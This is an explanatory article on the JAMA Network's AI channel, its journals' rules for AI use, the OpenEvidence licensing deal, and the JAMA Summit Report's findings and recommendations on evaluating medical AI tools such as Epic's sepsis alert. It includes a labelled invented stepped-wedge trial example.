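# The JAMA Network's work on artificial intelligence, its JAMA+ AI channel and the JAMA Summit Report

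## The JAMA Network and its AI channel

The JAMA Network is a group of 13 medical journals owned and published by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organization in the United States. The best known is JAMA, the Journal of the American Medical Association, a general medical journal that dates from 1883. JAMA Network Open also covers all of medicine, and its articles are free to read. The other 11 journals each cover one field: cardiology, dermatology, health policy, internal medicine, neurology, oncology, ophthalmology, otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), pediatrics, psychiatry and surgery. Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, a general internist and epidemiologist, is editor in chief of both JAMA and the network, according to her University of California, San Francisco profile. The journals' editors decide what to publish independently of the AMA.

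Research on artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine covers programs that look for disease in scans or retinal photographs and programs that estimate a patient's risk from health records. It also covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in response to a request. The Summit Report, which JAMA published in October 2025 after a meeting of experts, uses "AI tool" for any software, device or app that contains AI. The AMA prefers AI to stand for "augmented intelligence," to stress that the technology assists physicians.

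### What JAMA+ AI is

On October 8, 2024, the JAMA Network (2024) launched JAMA+ AI, an online channel that gathers research, educational reviews and commentary on AI from all 13 of its journals. The channel's staff add author interviews, videos of AI tools in use, medical news and a podcast. By contrast, NEJM AI, from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine, is a peer-reviewed monthly journal with its own research articles and benchmark data sets, according to NEJM Group's *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023). JAMA+ AI does not peer-review research itself, so the quality of a study there depends on the journal that accepted it.

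An author with an AI study therefore begins with one of the 13 journals. Smith (2024) described the process in *JAMA unveils channel devoted to health AI research, perspective*, an article for the AMA's news service. The author can write directly to the editor who handles AI at the relevant journal. If the journal's editors decide to consider the manuscript further, they send it to outside experts for peer review of its methods and conclusions, then accept or reject it. After acceptance, the channel's editors can feature the paper, which brings a study from a specialty journal to readers across the network.

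In early 2025, JAMA Health Forum, the network's health policy journal, published a study by Thomas Buckley, Arjun Manrai of Harvard Medical School and colleagues that compared an open-source language model with a proprietary one on complex diagnostic cases. *Making content about AI in medicine more accessible* (Zarefsky, 2025) reports that the two performed comparably. A hospital can run an open-source model on its own computers, so patients' data need not leave the building. The network also published a news article on the finding for readers who would not open the paper, and on April 4 Buckley and Manrai discussed it for 18 minutes on the podcast.

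The channel's first editor in chief was Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School who uses machine learning to study brain diseases. At the launch, Perlis was also associate editor for AI at JAMA Network Open, and Rohan Khera, who directs a cardiovascular data laboratory at Yale, held the same post at JAMA. Yulin Hswen is an associate editor at JAMA and JAMA+ AI and has hosted most of the recent episodes of the podcast, *JAMA+ AI Conversations*. Its episode notes still listed Perlis as editor in chief in March 2026 and Hswen as associate editor in June 2026.

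Perlis had two audiences in mind. The first was clinicians, researchers and policymakers who knew the buzzwords but felt unable to read an AI paper critically. Perlis thought JAMA's readers already had much of the knowledge they needed and could use it if someone could "demystify the technology." The second was computer scientists, engineers and other developers who wanted to apply AI to health and might never have read JAMA.

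The podcast serves both groups. It had released 71 episodes by June 4, 2026, at first weekly and later about every two weeks. Episodes from the spring of 2026 covered language models that read a patient's entire record, the use of AI to monitor drug safety in pregnancy, and chatbots in young people's mental health care. In January 2026 Perlis interviewed ChatGPT, in voice mode, about ELIZA and PARRY, two chatbots from half a century ago. Many guests are authors of papers in the journals, but some come from industry. Four of the nine episodes between August and November 2025 featured a senior figure from Microsoft, Google or Insitro, a biotech company that applies AI to drug discovery. These interviews help clinicians understand how developers think, but they are also the part of the channel furthest from peer review, since only the host is there to question what a company's representative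 says about its work.

### What the journals ask of AI studies

*Roy Perlis, MD MSc Appointed as Editor in Chief* (Nonacs, 2024) notes that the network committed at the launch to holding AI to the same standards as any other medical innovation. JAMA Network Open was receiving dozens of manuscripts each month about the clinical use of chatbots, so its editors had to decide how to apply those standards to language models. Mass General's *JAMA Network Open Publishes Criteria for Manuscripts Reporting Clinical Use of AI* summarizes their criteria.

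Several of the editors' recommendations follow from how language models behave. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the editors want authors to address replication. Small changes in wording can also change an answer, so authors should try alternative prompts. They should examine the wrong answers as well as count the right ones, because a harmless slip and a dangerous recommendation count equally in an accuracy score. The editors encourage comparison with an established expert source and expect authors to consider clinical relevance, fairness and confidentiality. They advise against submitting papers that merely compare versions of a language model, which rarely interest nonspecialists. Such comparisons can also be out of date before peer review is over.

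Specialty journals have also called for papers on AI. Gross, Richman and colleagues (2025) did so on behalf of JAMA Internal Medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinical Care*.

### Rules on authors' and reviewers' use of AI

The journals also set rules on using AI to write papers. In 2023 they began requiring authors and peer reviewers to state whether they had used it. The early rules left much to authors' judgment. In December 2024 the editors still only "discouraged" AI-created content such as images, according to slides in AMA's *AI in Scholarly Publishing* (2024).

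The network tightened the rules in August 2026. The revision includes a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, reasons for the prohibitions, and a reminder that authors answer for the accuracy of everything they submit, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from a US standards body for publishing and libraries. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary on a rheumatology news site, sets out the main provisions:

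| Use of AI | Rule | Where authors disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking grammar and spelling | Allowed | No disclosure needed |
| Preparing a manuscript, searching the literature, translating | Allowed if authors verify the result | Acknowledgment section |
| Research methods | Allowed | Methods section |
| Charts and other graphics of results | Allowed | Figure legend |
| Creating or altering clinical images, illustrations, video or audio | Forbidden outside a study's disclosed methods | With the research methods |
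| Generating or formatting references | Forbidden | |
| Drafting opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments | Forbidden | |
| Writing replies to reviewers or editors | Forbidden | |
| Entering a manuscript under review into an outside AI tool | Forbidden as a breach of confidentiality | |

A disclosure in the acknowledgments must name the software, its version and its manufacturer, give the dates of use, and describe what the software did and where. The authors must also confirm that they take responsibility for the result.

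Two of the prohibitions respond to problems editors had already met. They were receiving more manuscripts that cited nonexistent papers, some attributed to real researchers. They had also seen a surge of opinion pieces and letters, presumably written with AI's help, from people with no expertise in the topic. Data from the journals fit the second problem. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues studied the declarations submitted with 82,829 manuscripts between September 2023 and May 2025. The odds of declared AI use were 1.63 times as high for letters to the editor as for original research articles, and 1.44 times as high for Viewpoints, a type of opinion essay.

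Perlis and colleagues counted 2,257 manuscripts (2.7%) whose authors declared AI use, and the monthly share rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. Half of the stated reasons concerned language and editing, about 12% data analysis and about 8% drafting. A later count put the share at 3.3%, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report. Reviewers declared AI use even more rarely, with a highest rate of 0.9% at any of the journals. Those who declared it took 12.6 days over their reviews, compared with 11.8 for those who did not.

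These figures almost certainly understate how much authors use AI. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at the BMJ Group, a British publisher. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts, while earlier studies had suggested rates between 28% and 76%. According to RheumNow, some authors do not disclose AI use because they fear it will prejudice the editors, and others because they do not know how.

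For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues ran 7,251 JAMA Network Open articles from January 2022 to March 2025 through Originality.AI, a commercial program that estimates whether more than a tenth of a text came from AI. The program flagged none of the articles from the first month and 11.3% of those from the last. Over the whole period, it flagged 6.7% of invited commentaries, the highest rate for any article type, and 2.2% of original investigations. The researchers then searched the acknowledgments for disclosures that a language model had helped with the writing. They found disclosures in 15 articles (0.2%), only six of which were among the 195 that the program had flagged.

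The detector is not fully reliable. In some months before ChatGPT existed, it flagged up to 2.2% of articles, most of them probably false alarms. It also failed to flag nine of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed help from a language model. It may have missed AI text in those nine, or they may have contained too little to reach the 10% threshold. But if its false-alarm rate stayed about the same, about 9% of the articles from March 2025 still contained a substantial amount of AI text. The 0.2% figure for disclosure is also uncertain. Wolfrath and colleagues searched for ten product names, so they would have missed disclosures that named only other tools, and the period they studied began well before the journals asked about AI use. They also counted only help with writing, whereas authors who submit to the journals declare every kind of use. These limitations make the exact size of the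 gap between detected and declared use uncertain, but they do not eliminate it.

The new rules will also be easier to enforce for references than for chatbot-drafted text. An editor can look up a reference and find that the paper does not exist, but no comparable check will prove that a chatbot drafted a letter. Wolfrath and colleagues warn against treating the detector's results as definitive for any particular article, so the journals still depend mainly on authors' honesty for opinion pieces.

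### The OpenEvidence agreement

In June 2025 the network agreed to let OpenEvidence, an AI company that Daniel Nadler founded in 2022, use its articles. OpenEvidence runs a search engine and chatbot for doctors. A clinician types in details of a patient's condition and receives a summary of the relevant medical evidence, according to KFF Health News' *AMA To Allow AI Startup Access To Medical Journals’ Content*. The agreement runs for several years and covers everything the 13 journals publish, including full text and multimedia, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*.

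The deal appeals to the journals because of the service's reach. Nadler said at the time that 350,000 doctors had registered and that the service handled 7.2 million clinical consultations a month. Bibbins-Domingo welcomed the deal as a way to make the journals' peer-reviewed science more accessible to practicing clinicians. The New England Journal of Medicine's publisher had signed a similar deal in February 2025, and Springer Nature followed in August 2026.

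The JAMA Network's copyright notice reserves the rights to text and data mining and to AI training, so companies need permission to use the articles for either purpose. Even Wolfrath and colleagues, who studied an open-access journal, obtained its consent before downloading its articles automatically. The OpenEvidence agreement grants some permission, but its published terms do not make clear how much. Under those terms, the journals' content will "inform answers" on the platform, which could mean either retrieval or training. In retrieval, the software searches the articles for each question and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Training a model on the articles permanently changes its internal settings.

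The difference matters most when an article turns out to be wrong. If a journal retracts a paper, the operator of a retrieval system can delete it from the library so that later answers don't draw on it, but removing it from a model already trained on it is harder. The Springer Nature agreement is more explicit about how the content will be used. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) states that physicians will be able to "retrieve and cite" the publisher's content during patient care, which suggests retrieval but does not rule out training.

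The *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker*, kept by the higher education research organization Ithaka S+R, lists several open questions about licensing deals. These include the price, whether authors can opt out, whether an answer will link back to the original article, and how AI systems handle corrections and retractions. Fierce Healthcare's account of the JAMA deal answers none of these questions. It also gives no starting year for the content, whereas OpenEvidence (2025) announced that its agreement with the New England Journal of Medicine's publisher covers content back to 1990.

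The deal also creates a possible conflict of interest, because OpenEvidence makes an AI tool for clinicians and the network's journals publish evaluations of such tools. Readers of a future JAMA study of OpenEvidence or a competitor would have good reason to want to know the deal's terms, although the deal itself does not show that the company influences any editor's decisions.

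## What the Summit Report found about the evidence for medical AI

On October 15 and 16, 2024, a week after JAMA+ AI opened, more than 50 experts met at a JAMA Summit to discuss how to test, regulate and monitor AI tools in health care. The journal's summits bring together leaders from different sectors to debate a problem in medicine and look for practical steps. The 2023 summit covered clinical trials and the 2025 summit covered firearm violence, according to JAMA Network's *What's Next for AI in Health Care?* (2025). A summit on obesity followed in May 2026, as the AMA Foundation announced.

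The report of the AI meeting, *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, appeared a year later, on October 13, 2025. Angus, Khera and colleagues, 51 authors in all, came from universities, health systems, technology companies and other bodies. On the JAMA+ AI podcast, lead author Derek Angus, a critical care physician in Pittsburgh, compared medicine's position to getting the keys to an extremely fast car and then finding no highways, no guardrails and nobody who has learned to drive.

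The Summit Report synthesizes published research and expert opinion. It presents no new study, so each figure in it is only as reliable and as recent as its source.

### Four kinds of AI tool

Angus and colleagues sort AI tools by who uses them and for what. Clinical tools help clinicians diagnose or treat patients. Examples include software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and alerts that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most published evaluations are of clinical tools. About 90% of US health systems use some form of AI in medical imaging, and many have alerts built into their electronic health records, partly because these seem cheap to switch on. Other clinical tools have spread slowly. Hospitals must pay for the license, training, maintenance and monitoring, and insurers rarely reimburse these costs.

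By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for imaging. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the total had reached 1,614 by September 2026, with 1,230 in radiology. AI devices have therefore remained concentrated in imaging as their number has grown. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that an analysis of the FDA's list to the end of 2025 found nine devices in pathology and none reviewed by a psychiatry panel.

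People use direct-to-consumer tools for their own health, often without a clinician. These tools include apps that diagnose a rash from a phone photograph and chatbots that offer mental health support. Angus and colleagues report that there are more than 350,000 mobile health apps, many of which use AI, and estimate that three in ten adults worldwide have used one. Researchers have evaluated only a tiny fraction of these apps. Some of those they studied helped users, but others gave harmful advice or too little support in a mental health crisis. These findings do not appear to have slowed the market's growth.

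Health systems are also quickly buying business operations tools to schedule staff, manage beds and send bills. Almost nobody has studied how these tools affect patients, although the effects could be large. Software that rearranges an operating room's schedule, for instance, can change how long someone waits for urgent surgery. If patients then do better or worse, the hospital may never connect the change with the software.

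When the Summit Report came out, no study had examined whether AI had changed the rate of denials in prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Hospitals now use AI to write the requests, and insurers use it to judge them. Many US physicians believe that insurers' tools are causing harmful denials, while insurers defend the tools.

Hybrid tools combine business and clinical functions. The best known is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation, drafts the notes and the bill, and may also suggest diagnoses. Scribes are spreading very quickly, and both patients and clinicians seem to like them. Published evaluations mostly measure this satisfaction and clinicians' workflow, and give little information about the quality of care or patients' health.

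Adoption has far outpaced evidence, most clearly for tools that are only indirectly involved in clinicians' decisions. Part of the reason is that hospitals seldom evaluate the health effects of any change to their business operations, with or without AI, as Angus and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why evaluation is difficult

An evaluation is useful to other hospitals only if they know what the researchers tested. For an AI tool, that includes the software, the screen that displays its output, the training users received, the task and the setting. The screen matters because a confusing one can make an accurate prediction useless. The setting matters too. A sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis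 model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to describe this way because it has no single task. Some tools also continue to learn during a study, so their accuracy can change while users are still learning to work with them.

Researchers also want to know how a tool works, to help them judge whether it will work elsewhere. Angus and colleagues distinguish three layers of understanding. Interpretability concerns the mathematics that turns inputs into an output. People can follow a simple formula, but they can learn little from the mathematics of a large neural network about how it will perform in a clinic. Explainability concerns the tool's behavior. Researchers run the tool on many cases, usually from old records, and study the pattern of its answers. This works even when the mathematics is opaque, but nobody can be sure that the cases covered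 every situation in which the tool will be used. The outermost layer is a test in live use. Only this can show what clinicians do with the tool's advice, because accuracy on old records does not predict it.

Measuring outcomes is expensive and may cost more than developing the tool did, even when hospitals use patients' records and ordinary research methods. Investigators may then give up, or study the tool only at a well-equipped academic center. Outcomes are even harder to measure for consumer tools that monitor healthy people for rare events.

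The Summit Report's example is the Apple Heart Study, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019, which tested whether a smartwatch could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The investigators enrolled 419,297 people and set up a nationwide telehealth service to follow up the watch's warnings. Over about four months, 2,161 participants (0.52%) received a warning of an irregular pulse, according to a 2025 review, *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that only 945 of those participants attended a first telehealth visit, 658 were sent a patch that records the heart's electrical activity, and 450 returned one that the investigators could analyze, or about one for every 930 people enrolled.

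The patches showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of those 450 people. Some of the other 66% may also have had it, because the condition can come and go and participants took 13 days on average to put the patch on. When the watch gave a warning while someone was wearing a patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. But MedTech Dive reported that too few patches came back for the study to meet its target for statistical precision. The study also had no comparison group, so even at this scale it could show how well the watch detected atrial fibrillation but not whether the warnings prevented strokes.

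### Cause and randomized trials

To learn whether a tool improves health, researchers must compare similar patients treated with and without it. A randomized trial does this by assigning patients to the two groups by chance. Angus and colleagues write that few AI tools have had such a trial. They consider it impractical to rely on conventional trials as the default, because trials are slow and costly and a tool with many uses might need several.

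The Summit Report describes other designs as more promising, such as the stepped-wedge trial, in which groups such as hospital wards start using a tool one after another in random order. JAMA published a stepped-wedge trial of electronic sepsis screening in 2025. Researchers can also compare existing groups of patients without randomizing anyone, but they then need detailed data and considerable statistical skill to rule out other explanations. Insurers and many other businesses routinely run quick randomized comparisons of two versions of a digital product, but health systems rarely do so for their business tools.

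A much larger trial, which randomized about 106,000 Swedish women, has since tested AI in breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. The cancer news service ecancer reported in January 2026 that, in interim results, AI had also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

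Finding more cancers does not by itself prove that women benefit, since screening can detect slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better guide because they include tumors that the screening missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers and weaker evidence that it helps them miss fewer dangerous ones, but it did not show whether fewer women died.

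This one large trial weakens the argument that randomized trials of AI are impractical, but it doesn't refute the claim that few AI tools have been tested this way. It also comes from imaging, where the evidence was already strongest. Screening suits randomized trials unusually well because a program already examines large numbers of women in the same way and can follow them afterwards. Most wellness apps and billing tools don't have either advantage.

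### A sepsis alert in numbers

Epic's sepsis alert is an example of a tool that spread before outsiders had tested it. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The software calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from a patient's health record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation in JAMA Internal Medicine, testing the tool on patients whose data Epic had not used.

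The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The alert went off in 18% of all hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). The other figures in the table are derived from these.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
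|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,100 | about 6,900 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,800 | about 31,500 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert identified 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases (33%). Only 12% of the roughly 6,900 patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

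The researchers also measured how well the scores ranked patients by risk. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

The gap came largely from how Epic defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what clinicians had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.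 *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in later tests elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust with its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The researchers set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the original. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm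 its staff with alerts.

These results leave out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing clinicians the scores. They counted between 2,366 and 5,832 sepsis cases, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition used to train the model, at one threshold the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to check 8.7 patients for each true case. The burden was nearly the same in Michigan in 2021, but the model caught a far lower share of cases there, although the two studies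 defined sepsis differently. The AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, a sign that a clinician may already suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in a similar check, so how much warning the alert adds probably varies between hospitals.

In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations still used the original model, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new one. Both 2026 studies support replacing the original model, but they measured accuracy and did not test whether the alert improved patient outcomes.

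### What escapes FDA review

The FDA can review software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which Congress narrowed in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the act excludes software for administration, patient records and healthy living unrelated to disease. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can review the basis of its recommendations themselves. Most business tools therefore need no FDA review, and companies can often avoid review of consumer tools by marketing them as general wellness products.

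The gap has widened since the Summit Report. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) and a companion document on wellness products. Software that gives a clinician a single recommendation used to count as a device. The agency now intends not to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). Use in time-critical decisions is also no longer enough by itself to make software a device, according to the National Law Review. This could affect sepsis alerts, although they must still meet the remaining criteria. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that some wearables that monitor the body without piercing the skin are now exempt too.

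Other agencies cover some of the remaining areas. The Federal Trade Commission enforces rules on privacy and false advertising for wellness products, and a federal health technology office offers voluntary certification for electronic record systems. Medicare's administrators regulate some prior authorization software. Angus and colleagues conclude that the United States has no comprehensive framework designed for medical AI.

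FDA clearance is also weaker evidence than it may sound. Of the 1,614 devices that Mesko counted, 1,553 (96%) used the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in purpose, technology and performance. The company does not have to show that patients do better with the device, or run a new clinical trial. Only 21 devices went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

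Generative AI fits this system badly, because the FDA judges a device against a stated intended use and a chatbot can do many things. As of September 2026, the agency had authorized no device based on generative AI. It invited comments until October 19, 2026, on a discussion paper about how to regulate such devices. The paper outlines a competence assessment loosely modeled on how physicians are trained and evaluated. Before a device reaches patients, it would undergo benchmark tests and clinical confirmation that it works as intended.

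### Who should evaluate the tools

No one has clear responsibility for finding out how an AI tool affects patients' health. Developers must supply the initial evidence for tools that the FDA reviews, but that evidence need not include effects in real-world care. For tools exempt from review, developers tend to test whatever helps sales. The maker of a wellness app may measure how many subscribers stay, and the maker of billing software may measure how much revenue it brings in. Government grants pay for independent studies of some tools, but not of many others. Patients have the most at stake, yet evaluators do not routinely ask for their views.

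Hospitals have a reason to check the tools they buy, but many lack the money and expertise. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The 2026 sepsis studies suggest he was too pessimistic about accuracy, since five health systems managed to measure it. But they were large organizations, most of them academic, and Epic's alert was unusually well known. A small hospital with the same alert would struggle to repeat the work, and measuring patients' outcomes would take even more work.

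## What the report recommends for evaluation and monitoring

A new drug or device usually follows a fixed sequence. A company develops it, researchers test it, a regulator authorizes it, and hospitals adopt it while someone monitors it for harm. Angus and colleagues argue that AI tools fit this sequence badly because they change quickly and many of their effects appear only once people use them. Evaluating every tool thoroughly with current methods would also cost too much, and nobody has a strong enough incentive to organize the work. The Summit Report makes four recommendations to address these problems.

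### Involving everyone throughout a tool's life

The report's first recommendation is that patients, clinicians, developers, health systems and regulators work together from a tool's design through its years of use. Patients and clinicians would help design the tool. After a hospital installed it, the developer would help staff test it locally and correct faults such as hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. Regulators, developers and health systems would agree on how to monitor the tool, including whether to measure patients' health.

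This is hard to organize. When a tool performs poorly, the developer may blame the hospital's training, and the hospital may blame the software. Angus and colleagues do not say who would bring the parties together or settle such a dispute.

### Measuring whether patients benefit

The second recommendation, for better measurement, addresses the Summit Report's central criticism of current practice. Angus and colleagues found little evidence that the many existing standards for AI tools are practical or deliver what they promise. These standards include reporting guidelines for researchers, "model cards" in which developers describe a tool's design and performance, and certification for hospitals as ready for AI.

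They also found that the proposed monitoring standards cover safety and procedure but not effectiveness. The standards rest on an unstated assumption that testing before sale has already proved a tool's benefit, or that nobody needs to prove it. A hospital could have an AI committee, trained staff and no reported injuries without knowing whether its sepsis alert had saved anyone.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and companies that proposes standards for medical AI, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance recommends that hospitals test their AI tools regularly, with the most frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, and assess outcomes relevant to each tool. But its section on monitoring offers no method for finding out whether the tool caused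 those outcomes, and the two organizations state that they did not intend the guidance to "validate the effectiveness of AI tools themselves."

Angus and colleagues want standards, training and resources that would let health systems measure a tool's effects during ordinary use. They suggest doing this with stepped-wedge trials, interrupted time series and A/B tests.

### An invented trial of a sepsis alert

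A hospital that has bought a sepsis alert for its 12 wards could test it with a stepped-wedge trial. It would divide the wards into four batches of three and draw lots for the order in which they start. No ward would have the alert for the first two months, and then one more batch would switch it on every two months. The figures below are invented death counts, which assume that each batch treats 100 patients with sepsis in every two-month period. Bold type marks the periods when the alert was on.

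| Batch | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | **17** | **16** | **15** | **14** |
| B | 20 | 19 | **16** | **15** | **14** |
| C | 20 | 19 | 18 | **15** | **14** |
| D | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | **14** |

Overall, 190 of the 1,000 patients treated without the alert died (19%), compared with 150 of the 1,000 treated with it (15%). That difference of four percentage points overstates the alert's effect, because the death rate was falling anyway, by one point every two months, and the patients treated with the alert mostly came later. Comparing wards during the same months removes that trend. In months 3 and 4, for example, 17% of patients died in batch A and 19% in the other batches. The gap is two points in every period that allows a comparison, half the overall difference.

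Drawing lots matters because managers might otherwise start with their best-run wards. Even so, doctors who work on more than one ward may carry habits learned from the alert to wards without it, which would shrink the difference between the wards. The alert may also lead staff to diagnose milder cases. The death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis would then fall even if nobody lived longer, so it would be safer to count deaths among all the wards' patients.

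Chance is a larger problem, because with 1,000 patients in each group, a two-point difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18% to 16%, even a simple trial that randomized individual patients would need about 5,500 people with sepsis in each group, and randomizing whole wards usually increases the number. The invented hospital treats 2,400 such patients a year, so it would need more than four years, and few hospitals could answer the question alone.

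### Two simpler designs

An interrupted time series needs no randomization. The hospital switches the alert on everywhere at once, and researchers compare the results with a projection of the earlier trend. If the invented hospital had done this at the start of month 7, researchers would have projected a death rate of 17% from the earlier rates of 20%, 19% and 18%. An observed rate of 15% would again have suggested a benefit of two percentage points.

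This design is cheaper, and researchers can often use existing records. But every ward has the alert, so there is no ward to compare against. If the hospital had changed its antibiotic policy in the same month, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the alert. Three earlier measurements are also too few to establish a trend with confidence.

Angus and colleagues recommend A/B tests for business tools. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each person or case to one of two versions that run at the same time. A clinic could send half its patients one appointment reminder and half another, then count missed appointments a few weeks later. These tests work best when results come quickly and one person's version cannot affect someone else. A sepsis alert fails the second condition if the same nurses care for patients with and without it. A hospital running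 a test must also choose an outcome that reflects patients' health as well as revenue.

None of these designs is easy to apply to consumer apps or general-purpose chatbots. Angus and colleagues call for new methods for both, and expect that some may depend on AI.

### A national source of data

The third recommendation is to build a nationally representative data system in three stages. The first stage would be a test set of old records from many health systems, which developers could use to check whether a tool is less accurate for particular groups of patients or types of hospital. CHAI has proposed something similar.

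The next stage would add regular updates on tools in use, because old records cannot show how clinicians respond to a tool. These updates would be modeled on Sentinel, an FDA-supported system that monitors medicines already on the market for harm. Data on AI would have to be more detailed than Sentinel's and cover how staff use a tool as well as what happens to patients. According to Angus and colleagues, Sentinel succeeded only after considerable work to make its data reliable and compatible. Companies may also regard information about their tools as proprietary.

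The final stage would be a federated network, in which each hospital keeps its own records. Researchers would send the same analysis to every hospital and combine the results. Such a network could run randomized trials large enough to detect the small effect in the invented example. It would need almost immediate access to data, and many institutions would have to agree on contracts and costs. It would also have to recruit ordinary hospitals, because those best equipped to join are often the least typical.

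### Incentives and the electronic-records precedent

The fourth recommendation is to change incentives. Angus and colleagues expect the market to provide some of these incentives, since developers may involve patients and clinicians in design if this helps sales. But the market could also reward tools that raise a hospital's margins while making care worse. They think the public probably won't learn much about the health effects of consumer and business tools without more regulation. They also propose federal funding to help health systems adopt compatible data standards and to support research on faster evaluation methods.

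Angus and colleagues cite the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act as a precedent. Under the act, the federal government spent $35 billion, which they call a relatively modest investment, to encourage the use of electronic health records. More than 97% of health systems adopted the records within a decade.

The program is good evidence that federal money can change what almost every hospital does, but weaker evidence that the money would produce good evaluations. A hospital that installs electronic records gets a system it uses every day, whereas much of the benefit of an evaluation goes to other hospitals, and each new tool or major update means paying for another evaluation. The program also left behind poor access to data and incompatible systems, which Angus and colleagues name among the main obstacles to a national network even though nearly every health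 system now has electronic records. To solve this problem, a second program would have to pay for data that hospitals can share.

### Cost, small hospitals and ethical review

Angus and colleagues say the network would need federal support, but they give no budget and name no agency to pay for it. This omission is the plan's most serious weakness, because they also describe a lack of money and incentives as a main reason evidence is now scarce.

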